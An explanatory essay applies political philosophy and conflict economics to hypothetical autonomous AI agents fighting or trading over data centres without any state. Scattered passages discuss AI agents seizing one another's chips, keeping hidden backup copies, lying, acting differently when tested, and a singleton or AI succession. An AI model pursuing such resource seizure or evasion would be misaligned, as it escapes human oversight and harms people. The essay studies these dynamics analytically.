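# Property and contracts among AI agents with no sovereign to enforce them

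## What it means for property and contracts to enforce themselves

Property and contracts normally rest on a state. Courts decide who owns what and who has broken an agreement, and officials make the loser comply, by force if necessary. A rule or agreement is self-enforcing when each party does best by keeping it, given what the others will do, even with no outside enforcer. Philosophers and economists have long studied such arrangements among people, firms and nations. If powerful AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue goals on their own for long periods, came to hold resources that no state could protect or seize, they might or might not respect one another's holdings and keep their agreements.

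Suppose two such agents, A and B, each run a data centre full of chips and could use more computing power. Neither answers to any court, and either could try to break into the other's systems or send machines to seize the building. At the outset, B has possession of its chips, which means it controls them for as long as nobody takes them. B has property once A and the other agents treat the chips as B's and leave them alone, even when they could take them. A contract is a promise about later conduct. For example, A might run B's calculations this week in return for B's promise to run A's next week.

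Chips are the kind of possession that leads to conflict. In *Of the origin of justice and property*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume divided what people enjoy into the satisfactions of the mind, the advantages of the body and external possessions. Nobody can take the first, and an attacker can destroy the second but gains nothing by it. Only possessions can pass to a new holder without losing their value, and there are never enough of them for everyone.

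### Hobbes's case for a sovereign

A sovereign is a power that can force every other agent in a society to obey its rules. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that without a sovereign there is no property and little point in making contracts. In his account, people are roughly equal, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with allies. Two people who want the same thing and cannot both have it become enemies. Anyone who plants a field or builds a house must expect others to come in force and take it. Everyone can see this, so it is prudent to subdue others before they grow dangerous, and even people content with what they have must do the same to survive.

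Hobbes called this condition war. He meant a standing readiness to fight, much as bad weather means a tendency to rain over many days rather than a single shower. Nobody then has reason to farm, build or trade, and a thing belongs to whoever can get it for as long as they can keep it. Greed is one cause, but A and B could also end up at war if each suspected the other of preparing an attack.

Contracts fail for a related reason. Hobbes distinguished immediate exchanges from covenants, in which at least one side performs later and the other has to trust it. In the state of nature, where there is no government, whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow, so any reasonable suspicion makes the covenant void. "Covenants, without the sword, are but words," he wrote. A sovereign solves this by setting a punishment larger than the gain from breach, so that one party can safely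 perform first.

Hobbes did allow that reputation gives people a reason to keep covenants without a sovereign. He imagined a "fool" who thinks it reasonable to break a covenant whenever doing so benefits him. Hobbes answered that once the other side has performed, cheating is unwise even in a state of war. Nobody survives there without allies, and a known cheat keeps allies only through their mistakes, which he can't count on. But Hobbes did not think reputation was enough. A small band of allies gives little safety, because a few extra fighters on the other side can decide the contest, and a large crowd with no ruler starts quarrelling once it has no common enemy.

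Three centuries later, Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, still found this view in the legal and philosophical tradition behind economics. According to that tradition, market exchange would be impossible without a third party to punish theft and broken promises.

Scholars disagree about what goes wrong in Hobbes's state of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes’s Moral and Political Philosophy* gives three interpretations. People may be too short-sighted to follow their long-term interest. Passions such as pride and envy may overrule the judgement of some or all of them. Or people may be perfectly rational but caught in a prisoner's dilemma. Patient AI agents without passions like pride and envy would escape the first two problems, but a prisoner's dilemma would still give them reason not to cooperate, at least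 when they meet only once.

### Equilibrium, the prisoner's dilemma and the discount factor

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each party, in which no party could gain by changing only its own choice. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) credit the game theorist Robert Aumann with the insight that equilibria can represent self-enforcing agreements.

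In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The only equilibrium is for both to defect, though both would do better if both cooperated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) labels the four payoffs T for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating against a defector, with T > R > P > S. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does, because T > R and P > S.

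Trade has this structure when nobody enforces delivery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a day on B's chips is worth 10 to B but 15 to A, because they suit A's work better, and that a day on A's chips is worth 10 to A but 15 to B. Each agent gets 15 if they exchange a day of machine time and 10 if both keep their own. An agent that uses the other's machines and then withholds its own gets 25 and leaves the other with nothing.

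Repetition can change the result, depending on how much the agents care about later payoffs. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight an agent puts on the next period's payoff relative to this period's. It can stand for impatience or for the chance that the dealings will continue. The mathematician John Nash noted in the early 1950s that the two are equivalent.

Suppose A and B exchange every day until one cheats, after which they never exchange again. The cheater gains an extra 10 today but loses 5 on every later day. With a discount factor of 0.5, those later losses are worth only 5 today, so cheating is better, but at 0.9 they are worth 45, so honesty is better. The gain and the losses are equal at a discount factor of two thirds. Patience doesn't guarantee that the agents will exchange honestly, because never exchanging is also an equilibrium.

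Under the rule in Telser (1980), *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, a party quits an agreement exactly when it would gain more by quitting now than the present value of what it expects to gain by continuing. No outsider decides whether a violation took place or sets the damages. The injured party can only end the agreement once it discovers the violation (Telser 1987, *A theory of self-enforcing agreements*), so an undiscovered violation goes unpunished.

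### Hume's reply

Hume also started from selfish people and scarce goods, but he thought property could arise before any government, as a convention. A convention is a pattern of behaviour that each agent follows because it expects the others to follow it. I see that I gain by leaving your goods alone provided you leave mine alone, you see the same, and each of us acts expecting the other to do so. Hume compared the parties to two men rowing a boat, who pull together by a kind of agreement though neither has promised the other anything. The rule gains strength slowly, as people learn from experience how breaking it harms them. He thought languages and money had developed in the same way.

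The course page for Pomona College's *Philosophy 33* describes the boat as a game. This game differs from the exchange of machine time in one important way.

| One party's choice, and the other's | Exchanging machine time | Rowing the boat |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates, other cooperates | 15 | best |
| Defects, other cooperates | 25 | second best |
| Defects, other defects | 10 | second best |
| Cooperates, other defects | 0 | worst |

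When one rower rows, the other does best to row too, so rowing together is an equilibrium and needs no overseer. Sitting still together is also an equilibrium, so a convention needs experience and example to start.

At first sight, A and B are playing the left-hand game. A gains if it takes B's chips while B leaves A's alone. Hume admitted that a single honest act can impoverish the person who does it, and that the benefit comes from the whole scheme of rules. An individual has reason to keep the rules only if they suppose that others will too. His argument therefore requires one agent's breach to affect how the others later behave. Everyone in a small group can see this effect, but Hume conceded that in a tribe or nation people's interest in keeping the rules is more remote, and they lose sight of the disorder their own breaches cause.

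Hume explains promises the same way. In *Of the obligation of promises*, he describes two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would gain from the other's help, but neither trusts the other to return it, so both lose their harvests. A promise remedies this because anyone who says "I promise" accepts "the penalty of never being trusted again" if he fails to keep it. The farmer who is helped first then has a selfish reason to return the help, because he will want help again from this neighbour or from others.

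In *Of the source of allegiance*, Hume argues that stable possession, transfer by consent and the keeping of promises all come before government, and that a small, poor society can live by them for generations without a state. He thought a large, rich society could not, because people prefer a present gain to a distant one, and that weakness does little damage only while there is little worth stealing. A data centre is worth far more than the huts and bows in Hume's example, so by his reasoning AI agents would start in the position of the rich society, unless they proved much more patient than people are.

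Sovereign states are rich and have no magistrate over them. Hobbes described kings as gladiators with their weapons pointed at one another, though he acknowledged that their subjects could work safely behind the border. In his later *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume pointed to rules that states find useful among themselves, such as protecting ambassadors and sparing enemies who surrender in war.

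### Why an agent might leave another's holdings alone

*Non-Legal Sanctions*, by the economist Stephan Panther (1998), sorts the forces that uphold rules without law into control by the other party, control by third parties, and internal norms. Five reasons for A to leave B's chips alone fit under those headings.

B itself supplies two of them. It can fight, and even if it loses, the fight may wreck the chips or damage A's own. It can also stop trading with A. In the example above, A would then lose 5 a day, but that loss matters only if A cannot seize what it used to get by trading.

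Third parties can deter theft in two more ways. Other agents who hear of the theft may refuse to deal with A. This is reputation-based enforcement, and it depends on the news reaching them and on their believing it. They may also punish A together when none of them could deter A alone. *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2012) presents a model in which such collective punishment deters wrongdoing without a central enforcer.

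The last reason is that A's own values may forbid taking. Hobbes thought that people who keep their word out of pride in not needing to break it were too rare to rely on. But he was writing about humans, and an AI agent's values depend largely on its training, so they could turn out better or worse than ours in this respect.

Both philosophers reasoned about people who needed one another because they were too evenly matched or too interdependent. If A can win with little loss, make everything it needs and defeat any coalition, the first four reasons all weaken, and only A's values would still protect B.

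### Singletons and multipolar worlds

Such a contest could end with a single winner. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A multipolar world instead has several independent powers at the top.

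A singleton might be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine, and it could contain many agents with different goals. It does not need a ruler. Bostrom imagined a moral code that requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough agents have adopted the code and can monitor compliance, the others benefit from joining, and if the code governs conduct closely enough, the result counts as a singleton. A rule that only forbids taking others' property would probably govern too little of their conduct to qualify.

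The distinction matters for deciding what kind of AI succession would be acceptable. Succession here means that AI systems replace humans as the agents that mainly shape the future. If one agent absorbs the rest, its values determine what happens to everything. Bostrom listed checks on the damage a bad state can do: rivals can overtake it, its people can leave, and its neighbours can intervene or offer a model for reform. None of these would work against a bad singleton, and a singleton with good enough surveillance might last for ever.

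A multipolar order has no built-in permanence. If its agents respect one another's holdings only while they are evenly matched, the variety of values among them is temporary. Someone who accepts a succession because many agents with different values would share the future should then judge it by who is likely to win. Even a multipolar order that lasts may not be good, because independent powers can fall into arms races or use up resources in a rush to colonise space, and competition among them can favour kinds of agents that nobody would have chosen. A singleton could prevent all of this, and Bostrom thought it more likely than not that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form one.

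### What each kind of evidence can show

Hobbes and Hume both cited peoples of the Americas as living without government, but Hobbes said they lived in violence and misery, while Hume said they lived in concord and obeyed a captain only in wartime. Neither man had been to the Americas. Good historical records can establish how long an order without a sovereign lasted, but it is harder to determine why it lasted, because any two societies differ in many ways.

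With a formal model, we can prove that honest trade is an equilibrium for agents with a given level of patience, but not that real agents are that patient or will settle on that equilibrium. Hume similarly called the state of nature a fiction but allowed philosophers to reason from it, just as physicists treat a single motion as if it were made of two.

Field studies of fisheries, pastures and other shared resources record who watches whom and how rule-breakers are punished, though usually in places where a state could step in. In a laboratory, researchers can change one condition and hold the rest fixed, but the stakes are small and the experimenter enforces the rules, as a sovereign would. Experiments with AI agents at least study the right kind of subject, but an agent may act differently when it recognises a test or holds real power, and the next model may behave differently. Property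 enforced by code, such as cryptocurrency, puts real money at risk under rules that software carries out. Its lessons apply only partly to A and B, because someone can enter the buildings that house their chips.

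## Models of the choice between producing and taking

Economists have turned Hobbes's argument into a question of how agents divide limited resources. Whatever an agent uses to take from others, or to guard what it has, it cannot use to produce. In the early 1970s Winston Bush, James Buchanan, Gordon Tullock and other economists at Virginia Polytechnic Institute began to model how people would divide their efforts without a government. Powell and Stringham (2009), in *Public choice and the economic analysis of anarchy*, trace the mathematical work to a 1972 article by Bush, which he and Lawrence Mayer extended in 1974. In Bush's model, people who meet can either respect each other's property or prey on each other.

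How much effort each person puts into stealing and defending depends on how much the others put in. Their choices and the distribution of goods settle at an equilibrium. Nobody has a right to anything yet, but holdings stay roughly stable because the gain from taking more wouldn't justify the extra effort. Bush concluded that people in this position put too much effort into predation and that all of them would gain by agreeing on rules. An agent would presumably accept only rules that left it at least as well off as fighting did, so the agreed property rights would favour whoever had done well in the fighting. Tullock expected the strong to overpower the weak and impose a government, though he thought everyone could benefit from it.

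A simple model in Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), *Economics of Conflict*, illustrates the waste from arming. Suppose that A and B, the two agents with data centres, both claim a stock of chips worth 100, and that each wins a share equal to its share of the total weapons. In equilibrium, each spends 25 on weapons and gets chips worth 50, for a net gain of 25. Each would gain 50 if they split the chips without arming. But an unarmed split is not an equilibrium, because if neither had weapons, either could win all the chips by acquiring even the smallest amount of weapons.

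### Contest success functions and decisiveness

A contest success function is a rule that turns fighting effort into winnings. The usual one is

p1/p2 = (F1/F2)^m

where F1 and F2 are the two sides' fighting efforts, and p1 and p2 are their shares of the prize or their chances of winning all of it. The exponent m is decisiveness, which measures how strongly a small advantage in effort raises the share an agent wins. If A makes twice B's effort, it wins 1.4 times B's share when m is 0.5, twice when m is 1 and eight times when m is 3. As m grows without limit, the larger force becomes certain to win, as Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out.

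High decisiveness means that luck counts for little, so the side that makes slightly more effort can rely on doing better. It does not mean that the stakes are high. Decisiveness depends on military technology and organisation. *Anarchy* (Skaperdas, 2005) suggests that the large armies and artillery of the Thirty Years' War made fighting more decisive than it had been under the feudal levies of medieval Europe.

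Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of these functions in 2007. Most modellers assume that m is at most 1. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) explain in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* that this guarantees an equilibrium in which neither side has to choose its effort at random. Modellers therefore adopt the assumption for mathematical convenience, not because of evidence about weapons, but the next model depends on whether it is true.

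### Hirshleifer's conditions for a stable anarchy

The economist Jack Hirshleifer studied fights over durable resources, such as land, which the winner can use to support its next fight. His examples of anarchy included states competing for the globe's resources, gangs in Prohibition-era Chicago and male elephant seals fighting over females. He argued that such a contest can settle into a stable pattern, so anarchy is not chaos. He distinguished it from "amorphy", in which nobody holds resources long enough to defend them, as with fish in the open sea. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) concluded that anarchy lasts only if decisiveness, the degree to which greater fighting effort brings greater success, is low enough and incomes stay above the minimum needed for survival.

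The condition on decisiveness follows from the contest success function. Suppose each agent devotes a fixed fraction f of its resources to fighting. Once the shares have settled, agent 1's fighting effort is f1 times its share p1, and agent 2's is f2 times p2, both multiplied by the same total. Putting these efforts into the function gives

p1/p2 = (f1p1/f2p2)^m

and moving the shares to one side gives

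p1/p2 = (f1/f2)^(m/(1−m)).

Suppose, as an invented example, that A and B start with equal holdings, and that A always devotes 20% of its resources to fighting and B 10%. When m is 0.5, A holds 1.4 times as much as B after one round of fighting and 1.7 times as much after two, and its lead levels off at 2 to 1. A can use its winnings to fight more, but each increase in fighting gains it less than the one before. When m is two thirds, the lead levels off at 4 to 1. When m is 0.9, the lead reaches 58 to 1 after ten rounds and levels off only at 512 to 1.

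When m is 1, A's lead keeps doubling every round. When m is above 1, the agents can't keep a stable division even if they fight equally hard. For example, if m is 2 and both devote the same fraction to fighting, a 1% lead in holdings grows to more than 26,000 to 1 in ten rounds. When m is below 1, a lead between agents that devote the same fraction to fighting shrinks and eventually disappears. If m is 0.5, a lead of 16 to 1 falls to 4 to 1 after one round and 2 to 1 after the next. The same starting gap can therefore vanish or become a monopoly depending on m, which nobody has measured.

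The agents would also choose how much to fight. Suppose two evenly matched agents each choose what fraction of their resources to devote to fighting, aiming to end up with the most output once the shares have settled. If output is proportional to the resources left for production, each chooses m/(2−m). The table gives the results when the agents would produce 50 each, or 100 in total, if neither fought.

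| Decisiveness (m) | Lead after one round from fighting twice as hard | Lead once shares settle | Fraction each matched agent chooses to spend on fighting | Output left to each matched agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 33% | 33 |
| 2/3 | 1.6 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 50% | 25 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 to 1 | 512 to 1 | 82% | 9 |

This is why a minimum income matters. For A and B, it would be what they need for electricity and replacing worn-out chips. If that came to 20 each, the order would fail once m passed 0.75, well before it reached 1, because both agents would put so much into fighting that they could not keep themselves running.

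Crowding has a similar effect. Suppose m is 0.5 and the same resources are open to any number of matched agents. Two agents get 33 each, three get 20 each and ten get only about 5 each, because each agent has more rivals to fight and the resources are split more ways. If each agent needs an income of at least 20, the resources can support five peaceful agents but only three under anarchy. An order like this could therefore lose much of its variety even if no agent is much stronger than the others.

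Hirshleifer thought that a failed anarchy could break down into amorphy or be replaced by tyranny or some other form of control. Even a stable anarchy would be a poor substitute for property. A would leave B with some of B's chips only because taking more wouldn't be worth the effort, and both would have to keep fighting or preparing to fight.

### When agents can stay unarmed

Unarmed peace is impossible under the usual contest success function because the first weapon wins everything. Hirshleifer's 1989 paper proposed an alternative in which the result depends on the difference between the two efforts and not on their ratio:

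p1 = 1/(1 + exp(k(F2 − F1)))

Here k plays a role similar to decisiveness. An agent that spends nothing on weapons still keeps a share of the prize, and the first unit of weapons raises that share only a limited amount. When k is 0.04 and both sides are unarmed, that unit raises an agent's share by about one percentage point. If the prize is worth 100, the agent spends 1 to gain about 1, so neither side has reason to arm. If the prize were worth 200, the agent would gain about 2, so arming would be worthwhile.

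One side may also give in. In another of his examples, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first spends about 66 on fighting and takes 93% of the prize, while the second spends nothing and keeps 7%. No fight takes place because the second side doesn't resist, but its holdings are hardly secure.

Hirshleifer thought the ratio function suited an open battlefield where both sides are well informed and fight without letting up, while the difference function suited conflicts with refuges, poor information and victors who tire or lose interest. An AI agent with hidden copies of itself in many places would have such a refuge, but a rival that could search thoroughly and never tired would bring the conflict closer to the open battlefield.

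Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, found that agents who must choose between production and coercion need not end up in conflict, even if they meet only once. Two agents stay unarmed only if each would lose more than it gained by moving its first unit of effort from production to weapons. Suppose A and B together produce 200 and expect to get half each. If A moves one unit of effort to weapons, total output falls by 1, and A bears half of that loss, or 0.5. Arming is not worthwhile for A if the weapons raise its share by less than a quarter of a percentage point, which is 0.5 out of 200. The same must hold for B.

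The less productive of two agents gives up less by arming, so it is more likely to break the peace. In the 2005 version of the model, where the two sides are equally good at making and using weapons, the less productive side makes more of them. If A is four times as productive as B and m is 1, A makes half as many weapons as B and ends up with a third of the total output, provided both still produce something. Skaperdas mentions work by Gonzalez, who found that an agent might refuse a better production technology, even a free one, because adopting it would put the agent at a disadvantage. By this logic, A might have reason not to use a better chip design.

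Skaperdas warned against applying this result too literally, since it does not hold for every way of producing goods, and some productive societies have also been powerful. It would be even less reliable for AI agents if the abilities that made them productive also made them good at fighting, because the more capable agent could then have both the larger output and the better weapons. When the sides differ in resources instead, the poorer side often devotes a larger fraction of its resources to fighting, a tendency Hirshleifer called the paradox of power.

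Agents that do arm can still avoid open war. Suppose A and B have an equal chance of winning goods worth 100, but a war would destroy a fifth of them. Each expects 40 from fighting and can get 50 by dividing the goods equally. They have more reason to settle if they dislike risk, or if a war might leave each with a bad mix of goods, such as plenty of chips and too little electricity. The threat of war then enforces the bargain. But a better-armed agent can get better terms, so both keep arming, and if the balance of weapons changes, either may demand a new division.

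### Fortifications

In the models so far, the same effort serves for attack and defence. Grossman and Kim's *Swords or Plowshares* (1995) separates offensive weapons from fortifications, which can only protect what an agent already has. It focuses on a possible "nonaggressive equilibrium", in which nobody spends anything on offensive weapons and claims to property are fully secure. This is much closer to Hume's idea of property than Hirshleifer's continual fighting is, though it still depends on force.

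A simplified example shows how such an equilibrium can arise. B has chips worth 100 and spends H on fortifications. A sees the fortifications and then decides how much to spend on an attack, G. B keeps the fraction 1/(1 + θG/H) of its chips, where θ measures how effective attack is compared with defence. Suppose θ is 0.2 and B spends 20. A's first unit of attack would capture chips worth about 1, which only covers its cost, and each further unit would capture less. So A does not attack, and B keeps all its chips at a cost of 20.

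Complete deterrence costs B 100 times θ. It is B's best choice when θ is at most one half, meaning that a unit of defence counts for at least twice as much as a unit of attack. When θ is 1, complete deterrence would cost as much as the chips are worth, so B does better to spend 25 on fortifications and lose half the chips to A, which also spends 25.

Deterrence in this game depends on the order of moves. Duffy and Kim (2003), in *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, describe the game from Grossman and Kim's paper as one in which the defender moves first and the attacker sees what it has done. If both had to choose at once, B would have no reason to build defences against an attack it did not expect, and A would then have a reason to attack. Walls deter because an attacker can see them before it decides whether to attack. Software defences may deter less well, because B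 might have to reveal how they work to convince A that they are strong.

Deterrence is also harder when there are many agents. In a later model by Grossman and Kim, which Duffy and Kim tested in the laboratory, each agent chooses to be a producer or a predator. Producers divide their time between production and defence, and predators share what they take. When attack is 3.4 times as effective as defence, 77% of agents are predators in equilibrium, and producers spend 77% of their time on defence. Each agent consumes about 5% of what it would if all agents spent all their time producing.

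If every producer spent slightly more than 77% of its time on defence, predators would do worse than producers, and everyone would switch to production. Each agent would then consume more than four times as much as before. But once the predators were gone, any one producer could gain by dropping its own defence, because one producer's defence has too little effect on the number of predators to be worth its time. By contrast, B's fortifications in the two-agent example deter A directly. In Duffy and Kim's version, a government solves this problem by setting the level of defence for all producers. They allow that this government could be a loose confederation of producers, but it would still have to make its members comply.

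### Trade, promises and third parties

The contests above leave out much of what Hume relied on. In Hirshleifer's model, A gains nothing from B except what it can take, so A has no trade to lose by attacking. But adding trade would not always make the agents more peaceful. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that when agents can trade the resource they are fighting over, they may arm so much more that the extra arming uses up more than they gain from trade.

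In these models, promises bind agents only to the extent that threats back them. Hirshleifer accepted that all sides could gain from a peaceful settlement, but held that under anarchy there was "no superior authority to enforce any such agreement". His contestants also have no reputations, so an agent that broke its word in the last round fights the next round on the same terms as one that kept it.

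As Garfinkel and Skaperdas explain, the usual contest success function makes the result between two agents depend only on their own weapons. A third agent can be another rival, but it cannot defend one of them against the other unless the modeller adds alliances. The basic model therefore cannot represent Hobbes's account of weak people joining forces against a strong one.

Dowd (1997), in *Anarchy, Warfare, and Social Order*, based a reply to Hirshleifer on these omissions. He agreed that a violent order tends to be fragile but argued that Hirshleifer had overlooked peaceful anarchy. Because fighting uses up resources, the parties have an incentive to agree on ownership rules or take their disputes to an arbitrator. A party that ignored a ruling against it could forfeit a bond posted in advance, or others could refuse to deal with it. Dowd cited medieval merchants and the American West as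 examples of people keeping order this way. In Stringham's collection *Anarchy, State and Public Choice* (2005), younger economists made similar replies to Bush and his colleagues, and Jason Osborne concluded that people would cooperate much more than Bush had expected.

As Dowd argued, the losses from fighting give agents a reason to want arbitration, but they also need a reason to obey a ruling against them. A bond gives them that reason only if its holder is honest and neither party can take the money back, and a boycott hurts only an agent that needs the others.

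## Models of ownership and law as coordination

An agent can have a reason to give way even when nobody holds a bond or threatens a boycott. If it expects the other side to fight, and would probably lose more than it gained by fighting back, it does best to leave. Ownership can settle which side fights and which side leaves. Biologists modelled this for animals that compete over territory and mates. In their models, natural selection takes the place of reasoning, because strategies that leave more offspring become more common. The same arithmetic applies to agents that learn which strategies gain them more.

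### Hawks, Doves and Bourgeois

In the Hawk-Dove game, two animals meet over a single prize. A Hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt. A Dove makes threats but retreats if the other attacks, and two Doves have equal chances of getting the prize. Suppose the prize adds 4 to an animal's score and an injury subtracts 10. When two Hawks fight, each has an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 10, so each averages −3. A Hawk that meets a Dove gets 4, and two Doves average 2 each.

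A population of Doves is not stable, because a single Hawk among them would get 4 every time. A population of Hawks is not stable either, because a Dove that always ran away would get 0, which is better than −3. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) show in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* that the population settles where the chance of playing Hawk equals the value of the prize divided by the cost of injury, which is 40% here. Hawks and Doves then both average 1.2. They would average 2 if nobody fought, but two Hawks meet in 16% of encounters, and their injuries account for the difference.

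Now suppose one animal in each encounter already has the prize and the other is an intruder, and each animal is the owner half the time. Maynard Smith (1982), in *Asymmetric games*, gave the name Bourgeois to the strategy of playing Hawk as owner and Dove as intruder. The table shows each strategy's average payoff.

| Strategy | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove | Against a Bourgeois player |
|---|---|---|---|
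| Hawk | −3 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Bourgeois | −1.5 | 3 | 2 |

Two Bourgeois players never fight each other, because one is always the owner and the other always yields. A Hawk among them wins 4 from intruders but averages −3 against owners, for an overall average of 0.5. A Dove does better than the Hawk but worse than a Bourgeois player. So once everyone follows the convention, nobody gains by dropping it.

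The owner in this example is no stronger than the intruder and doesn't want the prize more. Ownership settles the dispute only because both can see who the owner is. In *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, Maynard Smith (1989) compared this to animals tossing a coin to decide the winner.

By the same logic, a population could follow the opposite rule, with owners always giving way to intruders. Its members would also average 2 and have no reason to change. *The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited* notes that this behaviour is rare in nature, which suggests the simple model leaves something out. One proposed explanation is that two animals following the opposite rule would have to swap places every time they met.

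Maynard Smith and Parker describe two experiments that fit the Bourgeois rule. Male swallowtail butterflies in California occupy hilltops where females come to mate, and a newcomer normally leaves soon after the occupant challenges him. A researcher named Gilbert let two males hold the same hilltop on alternate days for two weeks, then released both on the same day. They fought a long and damaging contest, as expected if each took himself for the owner. The primatologist Hans Kummer gave a male hamadryas baboon 15 minutes to bond with an unfamiliar female while another male watched. The second male then left the pair alone. When Kummer reversed the roles with a different female, the former owner left the new pair alone.

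### How a convention starts and when it fails

The economist Robert Sugden gives a similar account of property among people. As Hadfield and Weingast summarise it, people who repeatedly face rival claims come to rely on whichever rule stands out, such as letting whoever has the thing keep it. Nobody has to design or announce the rule.

With the Hawk-Dove payoffs, a small difference between how owners and intruders behave could grow into a convention. Suppose everyone starts by fighting 40% of the time, whatever their role. Then, by chance, owners begin to fight 50% of the time and intruders 30%. An intruder now averages 0.5 by fighting and 1 by yielding, so it should yield more often. An owner averages 1.9 by fighting and 1.4 by yielding, so it should fight more often. Each adjustment strengthens the reason for the other, until owners always fight and intruders always yield.

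But the convention holds only while the loss from an injury is greater than the value of the prize. If the prize were worth 12 and an injury still meant a loss of 10, a Hawk among Bourgeois players would average 6.5 and the Bourgeois players only 6, so everyone would end up fighting. This supports Hume's worry about rich societies. AI agents might reach that point sooner than animals do, because losing a fight might do little harm to an agent with backup copies elsewhere.

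Both sides must also agree about who the owner is. Maynard Smith and Parker found that a cue can settle disputes even if it doesn't predict who would win a fight, provided both sides read it accurately. Fights break out when they misread it. If A believed that an old deal had given it some of B's chips, both agents could follow the Bourgeois rule and still fight over them.

### Friedman on focal points

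In *A Positive Account of Property Rights* (1994), the economist David Friedman relies on focal points to explain which cue people will use. A focal point is an outcome that stands out, so that each side expects the other to choose it. Focal points are also called Schelling points, after the economist Thomas Schelling.

Friedman imagines two people who will win a reward if they separately pick the same number from a list that includes 2, 9, 25, 69 and 100. Two mathematicians would probably pick 2, the only even prime, while most other people would pick 100. Any number wins if both people pick it, so success depends on their sorting the numbers in the same way. He adds that a sufficiently powerful mind would find every number unique in some respect, so people succeed at this game partly because their minds are limited.

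That could be a problem for very capable AI agents, which might see a dozen equally natural ways to divide a stock of chips. Agents with different training might also find different divisions natural. Friedman expects violence to be especially likely where cultures meet, for the same reason. In the Hawk-Dove example, a Bourgeois player and a player following the opposite rule would fight whenever the Bourgeois player was the owner, and each would average −0.5.

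Focal points help explain why an agent might refuse even a small demand. Suppose A and B have agreed that each keeps its own data centre, and A then demands 1% of B's chips in return for continued peace. Handing over the chips would harm B much less than a war, but once B has given up 1%, nothing marks 2% or 10% as the place to stop. B would lose the only obvious line between them, so A has reason to believe B when it says it would rather fight. Friedman's real-world example is the Falklands war of 1982, in which Britain sacrificed far more than the islands were worth.

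Friedman recognises that long-run calculation does not always justify resistance, because an aggressor might be able to keep a surrender secret or commit to asking for nothing more. Drawing on the economist Robert Frank, he suggests that people can benefit from being the kind who fight anyway, because others then don't make the demand. Bluffing would be better still, but people are not good enough liars. AI agents might be better liars, which would make their threats less believable unless they could let others inspect how they make decisions.

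Contracts work in a similar way, according to Friedman. In his example, an orchard owner promises an axeman a bushel of apples for cutting down a tree that shades the orchard, then refuses to pay. The axeman is no stronger than before the promise, but his threat to cut down the orchard is now more believable. Demanding apples before the promise would have broken their agreement about who owned what, but demanding them now would restore an agreement, so he has more reason to insist and the owner has less reason to resist.

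A more common explanation is that the owner wants a reputation for paying debts and the axeman wants one for collecting them. Friedman replies that the axeman could just as well seek a reputation for extortion, or for enforcing every second contract. People treat "always enforce your contracts" as the consistent policy because of how they classify actions, so reputation itself depends on a focal point.

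Friedman's account assumes that the parties are about equally able to attack and defend, which limits how well it applies to AI agents. In a later essay, *A Positive Account of Rights*, he compares the way people defend their rights with the way animals defend territory. A territorial animal usually drives off trespassers because a fight to the death would harm both sides, but Friedman makes an exception for a much stronger trespasser.

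The other limit is that rules which grow out of deals between pairs tend to solve only problems between pairs. Nineteenth-century whalers had efficient rules for deciding who owned a whale that one ship had harpooned and another had brought in, because any two captains gained from such a rule. They had no rule limiting the total catch, which would have helped only if nearly all captains obeyed it, and they hunted one species after another almost to extinction. AI agents could similarly respect each other's ownership of chips but fail to limit an arms race.

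### Hadfield and Weingast on what counts as a wrong

Seeing who occupies a hilltop is usually easy, but judging whether someone has properly performed a complicated contract can be much harder. In *What is Law?*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast ask how victims can punish a breach together when each has its own idea of what counts as one.

The model has one seller and two buyers. Suppose A sells computing time to B and to a third agent, C. In each period, each buyer pays A 10 in advance, and doing each job properly costs A 6. Occasionally, A can save the 6 on one job by cutting a corner that makes the result worthless to that buyer. The discount factor is 0.9. These numbers, like those below, are invented.

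If only the cheated buyer boycotts A in the next period, A loses a profit of 4, worth 3.6 today, and still gains by cheating. If both buyers boycott, the loss is worth 7.2 today, and A does better by staying honest. So B and C each need the other to join the boycott to deter A from cheating.

But each buyer judges A's work by its own private standards. B's schedule may be so tight that an hour's delay ruins a job, while C would hardly notice it. So neither A nor C can tell which deliveries B would consider cheating. An announcement from B that A had cheated it would not be enough, because a threat deters A only if A can predict what will trigger it.

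Hadfield and Weingast's remedy is an institution that classifies conduct as wrongful or not but cannot punish anyone. They call its system of reasoning a common logic. Their examples include village customs as elders explain them, rabbinical teaching and the Law Merchant, the body of rules that medieval traders used. With this institution, A knows what it must avoid, and B and C know when to act.

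Buyers still need a reason to join a boycott, because boycotting means giving up trade that benefits them. Suppose a proper delivery is worth 20 to each buyer, and A gets a chance to cheat each of them in one period out of ten. Even if A takes every chance, buying from A is worth 8 per period on average. When A cheats B, C would have to give up that 8 to punish A for something that didn't harm C.

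C joins the boycott to show that it still finds the common rules useful, which the others don't otherwise know. If C kept buying from A, both A and B would infer that C no longer finds the rules useful. B would then see no point in future boycotts, and A could cheat both buyers freely. By joining, C keeps its own protection, which is worth up to 2 in each later period, a present value of up to 18.

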